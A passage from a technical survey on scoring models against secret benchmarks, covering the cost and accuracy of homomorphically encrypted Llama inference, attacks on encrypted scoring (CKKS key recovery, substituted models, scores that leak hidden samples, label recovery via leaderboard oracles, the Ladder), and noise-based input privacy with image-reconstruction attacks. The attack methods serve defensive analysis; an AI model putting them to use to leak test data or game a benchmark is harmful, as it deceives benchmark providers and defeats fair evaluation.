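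Many benchmark questions are longer than 128 tokens, particularly if the prompt includes instructions and worked examples. The data provider can leave the instructions and examples unencrypted if they are public, as in Park and colleagues' design, where the evaluator processes the public tokens at ordinary speed before starting on the encrypted ones. The public text has to come first because a Llama model's computation for each token depends on all the tokens before it. Everything after the secret question therefore has to be encrypted too, even a standard phrase such as "Answer with one letter". The evaluator learns the length of the encrypted part unless the data provider pads every question to the same length.

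### Answers of many tokens

A written answer takes one pass for the prompt and another for each further token. The evaluator stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache, so each new pass processes only one token. Under encryption, the cache consists of ciphertexts, and Yu and colleagues designed a layout that lets the evaluator add new tokens to it with little computation. They estimate that each layer takes 3.0 seconds per token, of which bootstrapping takes 1.8.

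The evaluator cannot read the scores, so it doesn't know which token comes next. The simplest solution is for the data provider to decrypt the scores, choose a token, encrypt its embedding and send that back. The data provider then has to stay online and repeat this exchange for every token.

The evaluator could instead choose the token under encryption. *MOAI* (2026) reports that finding the highest of Llama-3-8B's 128,256 vocabulary scores takes 2.5 seconds on a graphics processor. The result can be an encrypted list with a 1 for the chosen token and a 0 for every other token. According to *HE-Guardrail* (2026), multiplying this list by the embedding table gives the input for the next pass. But the evaluator can't see when the model has finished its answer, so it would have to generate a fixed number of tokens for every question or ask the data provider when to stop.

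A benchmark with 1,000 questions and 200-token answers would take 224 days to run on one A100 at Yu and colleagues' speed. It would take 77 days on eight RTX 4090s at the speed in the first version of Park and colleagues' paper.

In slides for a conference talk, Park and colleagues report much shorter times on eight RTX 5090s, with 15 seconds until the first token and one second for each token after that. At that speed, the same benchmark would take about 60 hours. Judging by the specifications that You and colleagues list, the newer card does integer arithmetic about 2.5 times as fast as the older one. Most of the improvement from 33 seconds to one must therefore come from better software or an easier test setting, but the slides don't break the time down.

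Many current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. A chain of 10,000 tokens would take nearly three hours per question at one second per token, and 11 days at 97 seconds per token. Both estimates are too low, because the attention step takes longer as the text grows. Yu and colleagues' encrypted cache takes up about 17 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens, so 10,000 tokens would need about 166 gigabytes. In their slides, Park and colleagues call it impractical to encrypt a whole conversation, including retrieved documents and reasoning, and propose encrypting only the sensitive part. That doesn't help much with a secret test question, because the reasoning usually repeats the question.

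When a model calls a tool, such as a program or a web search, its request is encrypted, so the data provider has to decrypt it, run the tool and encrypt the output. A web search would also reveal part of the question to the search company. Reading the output would then take the model a long time. If the system from You et al. could process a 10,000-token file in pieces of 128 tokens, at 94.5 seconds each, reading it once would take about two hours. A programming task in which the model opens dozens of files and runs tests after each change could take weeks.

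These estimates are for a model far smaller than the leading models of 2026. For larger models and longer answers, researchers have mostly turned to secure multi-party computation and secure enclaves.

### Accuracy compared with the plain model

Researchers often use perplexity to measure the combined effect of the polynomials and the small errors of CKKS. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 12 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

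Park and colleagues simulated the errors of CKKS in unencrypted models. With 12 bits of precision, perplexity matched that of an ordinary run, at 5.49 for Llama-2-7B and 6.13 for Llama-3-8B. With 9 bits, it rose to 5.51 and 6.33. The newer model was more sensitive to low precision, so a setting that works for one model may be too coarse for another.

When Fan and colleagues ran their polynomials without encryption, the perplexity of Llama-3-8B rose from 12.67 to 12.79, about 1 percent. They measured this on only eight passages of 128 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For the encrypted model, their results table has the placeholder "XXX" instead of a number. In a separate check, three encrypted runs on one prompt all produced the expected next token.

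Yu and colleagues tested their approximated version of Llama-3-8B on MRPC, a benchmark where the task is to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. It scored 71.57 percent, while the original scored 71.32. These percentages match 292 and 291 correct answers on the 408 sentence pairs in MRPC's validation set, a difference of one pair. About 68 percent of those pairs have the same meaning, so a model that always answered yes would score almost as well. The test is therefore unlikely to reveal small losses. On WikiText-2, both versions had a perplexity of 8.83 per word.

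You et al. decrypted the output of the last layer and found a relative error of 0.035 percent. An error of this size should change a multiple-choice answer only when two options have almost the same score. They didn't test the model on any task.

The evidence suggests that a carefully approximated Llama model loses little accuracy on ordinary English text. Al Badawi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for unmodified models from BERT-Tiny to Llama-3-8B. But none of the four Llama results above comes from running a complete benchmark on encrypted prompts.

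### Secret questions outside the calibrated range

Designers of an encrypted language model choose the interval for each polynomial by running the model on public text. Themis takes the smallest and largest values observed at each position in the model and widens that range by a factor of 1.2. Fan and colleagues found that the typical size of the values was the same for WikiText-2 and C4, a large collection of web pages, but that the values differed at some positions. They acknowledge that later inputs may produce values outside the intervals. Both collections consist of general text, while a secret benchmark may contain competition mathematics, computer code or rare languages, which could produce larger values.

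Outside the interval, a polynomial can go wrong very quickly. The following polynomial approximates SiLU between −4 and 4, with an error of at most about 0.11:

*p*(*x*) = 0.5*x* + 0.214*x*² − 0.0058*x*⁴.

| Input | SiLU | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 3.93 | 3.94 |
| 6 | 5.99 | 3.19 |
| 8 | 8.00 | −6.06 |
| 10 | 10.00 | −31.60 |

Real systems use higher-degree polynomials, which usually diverge from the function even faster outside the interval. The wrong value then enters the next layer, where it may fall outside that layer's interval too. The attention step also spreads the error to later tokens.

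Bootstrapping tolerates values outside the expected range better than the polynomials do. According to Park and colleagues, a value at twice its expected maximum loses two additional bits of precision in bootstrapping. They therefore use wider intervals for the polynomials than for bootstrapping.

Yu and colleagues found that a method designed for smaller inputs fails on a larger model, Llama-3-8B. Two earlier systems, NEXUS and MOAI, approximate the exponential in softmax without first scaling down the inputs. Llama-3-8B's attention scores cover too wide a range for this, and MOAI's version gave errors so large that the result was useless.

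With readable inputs, an evaluator could notice such a failure by checking the values inside the model. Under encryption, that check would need a deep approximate comparison, and only the data provider could decrypt the result. The data provider normally sees only the model's final output scores. It would notice absurdly large ones, but a moderate error looks the same as an ordinary wrong answer. An unnoticed failure lowers the model's benchmark score, and it can affect one model more than another because each has its own intervals.

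A data provider could reduce this risk by releasing a few old questions of the same kind as the secret ones. The model owner would use them to set the intervals, then compare the original and approximated models on different questions. A wider safety margin also helps, but by the bound above, doubling an interval's width can double the degree of its polynomial and add a level everywhere the model uses that polynomial. An owner who chooses narrow intervals to save computing time risks a lower score on unusual questions.

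## Attacks on encrypted scoring: exposed keys, substituted models and revealing scores

Encryption hides the test samples from an evaluator that sees only ciphertexts and follows the protocol. But the data provider's published results or a cheating evaluator can reveal secrets without anyone breaking the encryption.

### How a published answer can reveal the secret key

Li and Micciancio (2021) showed in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* that someone who has a CKKS ciphertext and its exact decrypted value can often compute the secret key. An honest-but-curious evaluator can do this using only the data it already holds.

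A simplified version of the encryption shows why. The secret key *s* is a list of numbers. To encrypt a message *m*, the data provider picks a random list *a* and a small error *e*, and computes

*b* = *a*·*s* + *m* + *e* (mod *q*),

where *a*·*s* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The ciphertext is the pair (*a*, *b*). Decryption computes *b* − *a*·*s*, which equals *m* + *e*. CKKS leaves the error in the result. An attacker who knows the ciphertext and the decrypted value *d* = *m* + *e* can subtract one from the other:

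*b* − *d* = *a*·*s* (mod *q*).

The key is the only unknown in this equation, and the attacker doesn't need to know *m*. Suppose the key is (3, 5) and all arithmetic wraps around at 97.

| *a* | *m* | *e* | *b* | Decrypted value *d* | *b* − *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 4) | 20 | 1 | 71 | 21 | 50 |
| (2, 7) | 8 | −1 | 48 | 7 | 41 |

The last column gives the equations 10*s*₁ + 4*s*₂ = 50 and 2*s*₁ + 7*s*₂ = 41, whose solution is the key, (3, 5). If the data provider had released the exact messages, 20 and 8, the attacker's right-hand sides would have been 51 and 40, and the solution would have been (11, 58), which is far from the key. The errors keep the key secret, and an exact CKKS output contains them.

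The real scheme uses polynomials with thousands of coefficients instead of short lists, so a single ciphertext can supply enough equations to find the whole key. Li and Micciancio tested the attack on the main open-source CKKS libraries, which they used to compute variances, logistic functions and exponentials. They ran each setting 100 times, and in most settings they recovered the key every time, within seconds. The attack was easiest on the libraries with the most accurate arithmetic. Some runs failed at high scale factors, where floating-point rounding made the decrypted values less precise.

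In an ordinary scoring run, the data provider keeps the decrypted answers to itself, so the evaluator never learns *d*. But if the provider publishes the exact outputs for every question, or sends them to the model owner to check the marking, the evaluator can use them with the ciphertexts it returned to solve for the key and decrypt the entire test set. Using a new key for each model doesn't help, because every evaluator holds a full encrypted copy of the test.

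Li and Micciancio's attack needs the contents of all of a ciphertext's slots at nearly full precision. In the CryptoNets layout, where thousands of images share a ciphertext, a file listing every image's exact score for one digit would come close to providing this.

An accuracy of 94.12 percent doesn't expose the key in the same way, because it depends only on which score was largest for each image, and the CKKS error rarely changes that. But if the evaluator does the marking under encryption, the count might decrypt to 9,412.0003, and the data provider should round it to 9,412 before telling anyone.

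OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure* describes a risk to data providers that share a key. If several organisations encrypt their data under a common public key and receive a result computed from all of it, one of them may be able to recover the secret key from that result and decrypt the others' data.

### Noise flooding and its price

A data provider that wants to release detailed outputs can add enough random noise after decryption to hide the CKKS error, a technique called noise flooding. Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues (2024) note that Li, Micciancio, Schultz and Sorrell proved in 2022 that Gaussian noise with high enough variance makes CKKS secure against this kind of attack. Library developers had begun to respond before then. Cheon, Hong and Kim (2020), in *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice*, examined the countermeasures in four libraries and added an extension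 to a fifth.

Flooding adds almost no computing time but uses up a lot of precision. Let *e* be the largest possible CKKS error, σ the standard deviation of the added noise and *n* the number of released values. An attacker trying to tell whether the values contain the CKKS error can improve on random guessing by at most about 0.2 × √*n* × *e*/σ. If the provider releases ten scores for each of 10,000 images and wants to keep this advantage below one in a million, σ must be about 63 million times *e*, which uses up 26 bits of precision. To publish outputs accurate to 12 bits, the precision at which Park and colleagues' language models matched an ordinary run, the evaluator would need to compute to about 38 bits. That requires larger scale factors and therefore larger ciphertexts or fewer levels.

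*Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures* (2024) shows that basing the noise on the typical error instead of the largest possible one, which saves precision, makes key recovery possible again. For example, when an evaluator adds 10,000 independent ciphertexts, their errors partly cancel and the total error is typically about 100 times that of a single ciphertext. If it adds 10,000 copies of the same ciphertext, the errors don't cancel and the total is 10,000 times that of a single ciphertext, so noise chosen for independent ciphertexts would be 100 times too small.

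Exact schemes such as BFV and BGV remove the error during decryption. Li and Micciancio proved that seeing decrypted results doesn't help an attacker break such a scheme, but the proof requires decryption to be correct practically every time. Most fast implementations accept a noticeable chance of a wrong result to use smaller parameters. An attacker who sees a wrong result learns that the hidden error was unusually large, and can recover the key by collecting enough of these clues. A data provider that uses an exact scheme should therefore choose parameters that make decryption failures negligibly rare.

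For most benchmarks the cheapest defence is to publish only rounded totals. The cost is that outsiders can't check the marking question by question.

### An evaluator that runs a different model

Encryption doesn't stop a company from entering one model in a test and running a better one. A much larger model would take proportionally more computing time under encryption, but the company could instead substitute a version of the entered model that it has trained on similar questions, which would take no longer to run.

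A zero-knowledge proof like those in pvCNN would prevent this, but such proofs take a lot of computation. If the company also offers the model through an ordinary API, spot checks take less. The data provider mixes some questions it is willing to reveal with the secret ones, sends them to the API as well and compares the two sets of outputs. The evaluator can't easily treat these questions differently because they are encrypted too. If it substitutes another model on a tenth of the questions, chosen at random, the chance that 50 checks all miss the substitution is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. At the 94.5 seconds per prompt that You et al. measured for Llama-3-8B, 50 checks add 79 minutes on one H100.

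Spot checks are weaker evidence than a zero-knowledge proof. The company could serve the better model through its API during the test. The encrypted model also differs slightly from the original because it uses polynomial approximations, so the data provider has to accept small discrepancies. A lightly retrained model might differ little enough to pass.

### Scores that answer questions about hidden samples

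A malicious evaluator can also use the published score to read the test data. It cannot see the samples, but it can compute any function of them under encryption and make the score depend on the result.

Suppose the evaluator marks the answers itself and is meant to return an encrypted count of correct answers for 10,000 images. It could instead take the encrypted brightness of one pixel, a number from 0 to 255, add 9,000 and return the sum. The data provider would decrypt the sum and publish it as an accuracy between 90.00 and 92.55 percent. If the published figure is 91.37 percent, the evaluator can tell that the pixel's brightness is 137.

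Having the data provider do the marking makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. The evaluator could return the model's real scores for every image if a certain pixel is white, but replace half of them with plausible wrong scores if it is black. With a good digit classifier, the accuracy would be about 98 percent in the first case and close to 50 percent in the second.

The evaluator can also learn about the secret key by submitting a ciphertext it made up. In the simplified scheme above, the ciphertext with *a* = (1, 0) and *b* = 90 decrypts to 90 − 3 = 87, which reveals that the first entry of the key is 3. Noise flooding doesn't help much, because the key entry is now the message rather than a small error. Li and Micciancio point out that no homomorphic scheme can be secure against an attacker who can keep submitting its own ciphertexts and seeing the decryptions.

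But a single score carries little information. Accuracy on 10,000 questions has 10,001 possible values, or about 13 bits. A token from Llama-3's vocabulary takes 17 bits, so copying out a 100-token question would take about 130 published scores, or fewer if the evaluator compresses the text. Rounding to whole percentages leaves 101 values, which is less than 7 bits. A data provider can keep this leak small without any proof of the computation by limiting the number of runs and the number of digits in each score. If the data provider publishes the full outputs, a dishonest evaluator can put a whole question in a single ciphertext.

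### Weights that come back with the answers

The model owner can also lose its secrets if a third party runs the model. *SONNI* (Sperling and Kulkarni, 2025) describes the Silver Platter attack on this arrangement. The data provider encrypts its samples under one key, and the model owner encrypts the weights under another. The third party combines them using multikey encryption, a form of HE in which decrypting the result requires both secret keys. The model owner partially decrypts each result and passes it to the data provider, who completes the decryption.

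The attack requires the third party to collude with the data provider. The third party returns the encrypted weights instead of an answer. The model owner partially decrypts them but cannot see what they are, so it notices nothing unusual. The data provider then completes the decryption.

A benchmark gives the attackers many chances to do this. Llama-3-8B's 128,256 vocabulary scores take up four ciphertexts of 32,768 slots each. At one weight per slot, the answers to the 5,153 LAMBADA passages could hold about 8 percent of the model's weights. This danger does not arise if the model owner is also the evaluator, as in the language-model systems described above.

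The model owner can't simply inspect the results, because they belong to the data provider. Sperling and Kulkarni have it plant checks in the ciphertext instead:

1. The model owner puts random test inputs into some of the slots and shuffles all the slots, so the third party can't tell which are checks. It also supplies a random function for those slots, of the same form as the model.
2. The third party computes the model's answers and the check results together.
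3. The model owner multiplies every slot by a secret random number and helps the data provider decrypt the masked values.
4. The data provider rounds the check results and sends a hash of them, as Sperling and Kulkarni specify in the protocol listing. Without the rounding, small CKKS errors would change the hash.
5. If the hash is correct, the model owner reveals the random numbers and the data provider can read the answers. Otherwise it stops.

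If 10 of 1,000 slots are checks and the third party fills half the slots with weights, the chance that the weights miss all ten checks is about one in a thousand. For a model with 32,000 parameters, Sperling and Kulkarni calculate a failure chance of 1.51 × 10⁻²⁸ when the checks take up 0.2 percent of the batch capacity. The model owner has to take part in every run, which an owner that outsourced the computation may have wanted to avoid.

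### Circuit privacy

Even an honest evaluator can reveal its weights through the form of the ciphertexts it returns. For the linear classifier with weights 2 and −1, suppose the two encrypted inputs have the random lists (10, 4) and (2, 7). The evaluator multiplies each ciphertext by its weight and adds the products, so the list in the result is 2 × (10, 4) − (2, 7) = (18, 1). The data provider knows all three lists, so it can solve 10*w*₁ + 2*w*₂ = 18 and 4*w*₁ + 7*w*₂ = 1 for the weights without decrypting the answer.

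A scheme has circuit privacy if a returned ciphertext reveals nothing about the computation except its result, even to the holder of the secret key. Li and Micciancio note that the usual security definitions for HE don't include this property. A deep network's weights don't appear in such simple equations, but that alone doesn't guarantee they stay hidden.

To get circuit privacy, the evaluator can add a fresh encryption of zero to its result, which replaces (18, 1) with a random-looking list. It also adds a large amount of noise to the ciphertext before returning it, because the error in the result depends on the weights too. This noise reduces precision much as flooding does, but it protects the weights, whereas the data provider adds flooding noise after decryption to protect the key. When many numbers share a ciphertext, the evaluator also has to use one more multiplication to clear the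 unused slots, which often contain intermediate sums.

Circuit privacy doesn't stop the Silver Platter attack, in which the result is the weights themselves. It also doesn't stop a data provider from learning about a model through its ordinary answers.

### Recovering labels from changes in accuracy

Anyone who can submit answers repeatedly and see the score can work out the labels, however well encryption or noise protects the samples. Suppose a test has five yes-or-no questions with the hidden labels yes, no, yes, yes, no.

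| Submitted answers | Correct | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes, yes, yes | 3 | Three labels are "yes" |
| **No**, yes, yes, yes, yes | 2 | Question 1 is "yes" |
| Yes, **no**, yes, yes, yes | 4 | Question 2 is "no" |
| Yes, yes, **no**, yes, yes | 2 | Question 3 is "yes" |
| Yes, yes, yes, **no**, yes | 2 | Question 4 is "yes", so question 5 is "no" |

The attacker has neither read a question nor run a model, and its sixth submission can score 100 percent.

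Some scores reveal much more at once. Log loss, a common measure in machine learning competitions, is the average of −ln *p* over all questions, where *p* is the probability that a model gave to the correct label. Suppose an attacker gives "yes" the probabilities 0.731, 0.881 and 0.982 on three questions. If all three labels are "yes", the losses add up to 0.458. Before rounding, a "no" on the first question adds exactly 1 to the total, a "no" on the second adds 2 and a "no" on the third adds 4. If the reported average is 1.819, the total is 5.458. The extra 5 can only be 1 + 4, so the labels are no, yes, no.

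*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (2017) describes how Jacob Whitehill used this idea in the first stage of a Kaggle cancer-screening contest. Whitehill worked through the test set in small batches and reached a log loss of 0.00000, and fourth place among 848 contestants, without training a classifier for the task. The precision of the numbers limits how many labels one submission can reveal.

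In an encrypted test, the same attacks are possible because the evaluator can encrypt any answers it likes under the public key. The data provider can defend against them with almost no extra work by shuffling the questions and encrypting them afresh for each run. The evaluator then can't match questions between runs, and submitting a fixed list of answers reveals only how common each label is. If the samples were readable, even with noise added, the evaluator could often recognise a question from an earlier run.

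### The Ladder

Shuffling the questions doesn't stop a company from submitting many variants of a model and keeping whichever ones happen to score well. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind in *The Ladder* (2015). In a simple version, the attacker submits random lists of answers to a yes-or-no test, reverses the answers in every list that scored below 50 percent and takes a majority vote among all the lists. On a test of 10,000 questions, 1,000 random submissions would raise the score to about 60 percent, but the combined answers would still score about 50 percent on a new test. A company could do something similar by making random changes to a model's weights. Shuffling wouldn't prevent this because the model's answers would depend on the content of each question, not its position.

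Blum and Hardt's Ladder defence shows a new score, rounded to a multiple of a fixed step, only if it beats the previous best by more than that step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a step of one percentage point and a best score of 84 percent, a submission that gets 84.3 still shows 84, while one that gets 85.4 shows 85. Changing one answer in 10,000 moves the accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, so the attacker in the table above would usually see no change.

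The Ladder's best score provably stays close to the best true performance so far, with an error that grows very slowly with the number of submissions. The error shrinks with the cube root of the number of test samples, so halving it takes eight times as many samples. Small real improvements don't show up, and a model that fails to beat the leader gets no score. That is acceptable in a competition, but a benchmark usually has to score every model. The data provider could keep a separate ladder for each company, or accept only a few submissions from each and reserve a second set of questions for a final test.

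### Ring learning with errors

CKKS, BFV and BGV are secure only if the ring learning with errors (Ring-LWE) problem is hard. The key-recovery example contained a small version of this problem, in which the errors kept ordinary algebra from finding the key. In Ring-LWE, the key *s*, the random *a* and the error *e* are polynomials with *N* coefficients, where *N* is usually a power of two. The assumption is that nobody can efficiently distinguish pairs of the form (*a*, *a*·*s* + *e*) from completely random pairs. If this assumption is false, an evaluator could read the test samples directly from the ciphertexts.

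On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that weakens this assumption. A group of cryptographers, some of whom Anthropic had briefed in advance, assessed the algorithm in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). They give its running time as *n* to the power poly(*k*) × log *n*, where *n* is the number of coefficients and the rank *k* is the number of polynomials that a scheme combines. For a fixed rank, this grows far more slowly than the exponential time cryptographers had expected. Aaronson (2026) concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* that Ring-LWE can no longer be considered hard for quantum computers.

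The algorithm is impractical as an attack because it needs a large quantum computer, and CIRG estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of two US post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. Anthropic found no faster attack on mainstream lattice schemes using ordinary computers. But CIRG mentions a separate attack on structured lattices, based on an OpenAI result, that runs on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time.

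Encrypted neural networks are closer to the conditions that favour the quantum algorithm than those standards are. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the advantage appears only when *n* is extremely large, and that the standards use values from 256 to 1,024. CKKS often uses 65,536, in the same type of ring and at the lowest rank. From 256 to 65,536, *n* grows 256-fold, but (log *n*)², which sets the exponent of the new running time at a fixed rank, only quadruples. Increasing *n* therefore adds much less long-term protection against quantum computers than designers had assumed. CIRG's resource estimate doesn't cover CKKS, whose modulus and error sizes also differ from those of the standards.

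An evaluator could store encrypted test samples and decrypt them once a suitable quantum computer exists. For medical records, that could matter even decades from now. The risk to most benchmarks is smaller because they are obsolete within a few years.

Five days after the lattice papers, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they didn't name the algorithms. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already confirmed that the discovery concerns algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

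According to the joint statement, the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Two of those standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on a close relative of Ring-LWE, so this is indirect evidence that the undisclosed weaknesses don't affect Ring-LWE either. It doesn't guarantee that CKKS is unaffected, because the statement doesn't mention homomorphic encryption and the standards use much smaller parameters. The statement also doesn't offset the loss of confidence in Ring-LWE caused by the lattice papers.

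Other parts of an encrypted test may be more exposed. The parties still use ordinary internet cryptography to identify each other and exchange keys, and many zero-knowledge proofs, including Groth16, depend on elliptic curves. Until the companies name the affected algorithms, a data provider can't rule out someone impersonating the evaluator or forging a proof of the score.

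## Noise added to images and features: Shredder and its successors

Adding noise to the samples uses no keys, so it doesn't depend on Ring-LWE or any other hard mathematical problem. The difficulty is finding an amount of noise that hides an image but still lets a model classify it.

### The noise a formal guarantee requires

Local differential privacy has to hold for every pair of possible images, including those that differ most. A CIFAR image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. If each value lies between 0 and 1, the largest Euclidean distance between two images is √3,072, or about 55.4, which is the distance between an all-black image and an all-white one.

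Gaussian (bell-curve) noise cannot meet the strict definition of local differential privacy, so the usual version adds a small allowance, δ (delta), to the right-hand side of the defining inequality.

Tian and Tandon (2024), in *Inference Privacy*, give the standard deviation that is enough for any two inputs at most a distance *r* apart:

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) × *r*/ε.

With δ = 0.00001 the square root is 4.845, so at ε = 0.5 the noise on each value needs a standard deviation of 4.845 × 55.43 / 0.5, or about 537, when the whole range from black to white is 1. A more exact calculation lowers the figure to about 390, which still leaves the image useless. At 537, someone who knew that the image was either all black or all white could guess which correctly only 52 percent of the time, and photographs of cats and dogs differ from each other much less than a black image differs from a white one.

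Even at ε = 10, where the guarantee means very little, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 27, and the formula's standard proof only covers values of ε below 1. Practical methods therefore use weaker privacy standards. Some guarantee privacy only between similar images. Others offer no guarantee for any single image but measure how much information is left on average or how successful known attacks are.

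Tian and Tandon chose the first option. Their "inference privacy" applies the formula with a small radius *r*. At a radius of 0.1 and ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.48. But two images are 0.1 apart if one colour value in one pixel differs by a tenth of its range. The guarantee therefore stops the evaluator from telling two nearly identical images apart, but gives almost no assurance that it can't tell a cat from a truck. They prove that the guarantee extends to larger distances if ε grows in proportion, which gives an ε of 555 for the black image and the white image.

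Adding the noise to the model's output instead of its input reduced accuracy less. For a small network designed to react weakly to changes in its input, accuracy at this setting was 60.6 percent with output noise and 12.5 percent with input noise. But adding output noise requires running the model on the clean image first, so a data provider could use this method only if it already had the model.

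### Shredder: noise that the model tolerates

In *Shredder*, Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2019) looked for noise that a particular model tolerates well. A client, such as a phone, runs the first layers of a network, adds noise to the intermediate values and sends the result to a server, which runs the remaining layers. In a benchmark, the client would be the data provider and the server would be the evaluator.

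The system learns the noise in advance, without changing the model's weights:

1. It starts with random noise, one number for each intermediate value.
2. It runs training images through the first layers, adds the noise and runs the remaining layers.
3. It adjusts the noise by gradient descent to reduce the loss −ln *p* − α Σ|*nᵢ*|, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct class and the *nᵢ* are the noise values. The loss falls when the model becomes more confident in the right answer and when the noise gets larger. The constant α sets the balance.
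4. Once accuracy on held-out images is within a limit the user has chosen, the system fits a Laplace distribution to the noise values. It saves the distribution's two parameters and the order of the values from largest to smallest.

Mireshghallah and colleagues repeated this until they had 20 distributions. For each test image, the client picks one at random, draws new values from it and arranges them in the saved order. For example, if the learned noise was (3, −8, 6, −1) and the new draws are 5, −2, 9 and −6, the client adds (5, −6, 9, −2).

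The linear classifier from the first section shows why large noise can be harmless. Its weights are 2 and −1 and its bias is 4, so the sample (3, 5) gives a total of 5. Adding the noise (3, 6) turns the sample into (6, 11), and the total is still 2 × 6 − 11 + 4 = 5. A neural network's input can also change in many directions without much effect on the answer, and gradient descent can find some of these directions.

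The measure of privacy is mutual information, the average number of bits that the transmitted values reveal about the input. The table gives results for five image classifiers and one text classifier.

| Data | Network | Accuracy loss (points) | Information loss | Information left (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 1.34 | 93.74% | 18.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small CNN | 1.42 | 61.83% | 90.2 |
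| SVHN (house numbers) | Eight-layer CNN | 1.12 | 64.58% | 7.1 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 1.95 | 64.94% | 4,439 |
| VGG-Face (male or female) | VGG-16 | 1.68 | 74.70% | 7,269 |
| 20 Newsgroups (news topics) | Five-layer CNN | 1.99 | 72.95% | 7.8 |

The average accuracy loss is 1.58 points. Mireshghallah and colleagues give the average information loss as 74.7 percent, although the six rows average 72.1. Compared with encryption, the method adds almost no time. Over Wi-Fi, it was on average 1.79 times as fast as sending the whole input to the server, because the intermediate values usually take up less space.

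### What Shredder leaves exposed

Even when noise removes 94 percent of the information, the protection depends on how much remains. Telling 10,000 test images apart takes only 13.3 bits, and by the paper's estimate the noised MNIST values still contain 18.9 bits. For AlexNet, thousands of bits remain.

Mutual information is also an average, and Mireshghallah and colleagues acknowledge that it provides no guarantee for an individual user. If the noise completely hid nine of every ten images and left the tenth untouched, the information loss could be 90 percent even though the evaluator could still see a tenth of the benchmark.

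Arranging the noise in a saved order makes it easier to remove. The largest value always goes to the same position, the second largest to another, and so on, so two sets of noise drawn from the same distribution look very similar. With 1,000 intermediate values, an attacker who knew the distribution and the order, as the evaluator may well, could remove about 99 percent of the noise's variance by subtracting the expected noise. Learning the noise requires gradients from the later layers, so the model owner has to compute those gradients for the data provider, do the learning itself, or hand over the entire model. With the entire model, the data provider could run the test without any noise.

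Noise that avoids the information a model uses has a further weakness, because an attacker may rely on the same information. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) tested this on the internal values of language models. A trained attacker recovered 7.3 percent of the tokens when the noise was concentrated in directions that have little effect on the model's predictions, compared with 2.2 percent when the noise was equally strong in all directions. Shredder finds its noise differently, but its training also favors noise that has little effect on the predictions.

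### Noise chosen for each image

Shredder uses the same 20 distributions for every image, although the important part of an image isn't always in the same place. Kariyappa, Dia and Qureshi (2021), in *Enabling Inference Privacy with Adaptive Noise Injection*, use a small network on the client's device to decide how much of each pixel to keep. It gives the pixel a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and the client sends

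*x*′ = *w* · *x* + (1 − *w*) · *v*,

where *x* is the original value and *v* is random noise. Suppose *x* is 0.8 and *v* is −1.2. With a weight of 0.9 the client sends 0.6, which is close to the original, and with a weight of 0.1 it sends −1.0. For a model that detects smiles, the small network learned to keep the area around the mouth, in the green colour channel only, and to replace nearly everything else with noise.

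In a test on MNIST, the server classified digits as below 5 or not, while an attacker tried to identify the digit itself. The server was right 98 percent of the time and the attacker 48 percent. With Cloak, an earlier method that uses one noise distribution for all images, the attacker reached 97.8 percent at the same server accuracy. But 48 percent is still well above the 20 percent expected from guessing among the five digits on the correct side.

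This kind of privacy works best when the task needs only a small part of the image. A benchmark that asks which digit an image shows needs the same information that the MNIST test was meant to hide. Kariyappa and colleagues also train the server's model together with the small network, so the method can't be used to test a finished model without changing it. They expect the company that runs the model to supply the small network too, so the data provider would have to check whether it actually hides any information.

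### Rebuilding images with generative models

Attacks on split networks have improved greatly since the 2019 work that pvCNN cites. *Measuring Data Reconstruction Defenses in Collaborative Inference Systems* (Yang et al., 2022) overcame existing defences. The attack in *GAN You See Me?* (Li et al., 2023) revealed private information despite seven defences by searching only among images that a generative network could produce. Shredder was one of those defences, according to *DRAG* (Lei, Chen and Chen, 2025).

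Generative models help an attacker because they capture in detail what images look like. Many inputs could have produced a given set of noisy values, but most look like static, and the attacker can ignore those. Lei and colleagues use Stable Diffusion, a public model that generates images by removing noise step by step. At each step they run the model's current guess through the first layers of the target network, compare the result with the values the server received, and adjust the guess to reduce the difference.

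They tested this on 30 photographs and measured how similar the rebuilt images were to the originals, with 1 meaning identical. The average similarity was 0.93 for images rebuilt from the output of the last layer of CLIP, a widely used image model, while the best earlier attack reached 0.65. The average was 0.81 against NoPeek, a defence that retrains the first layers to reveal less about the image. DISCO, which deletes some of the intermediate values, reduced the similarity to 0.32, but it rose to 0.76 when the attackers ignored the values that looked deleted.

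Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *What Your Features Reveal*, tested a defence that combines NoPeek with Laplace noise. They trained their attack on 4,096 public images and the intermediate values that ResNet-50 computed from them, without access to the network's weights. An ordinary classifier recognised 71.3 percent of the images they rebuilt from an early layer without the defence, and 62.2 percent with it. It recognised 36.8 percent of the images they rebuilt from a much deeper layer without the defence.

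An attacker may need even less data. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026), an attack trained on 100 images outperformed one that used the network's weights but no images, and it also worked on classes absent from its training images. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes a similar threat from learned denoisers to text embeddings protected by noise.

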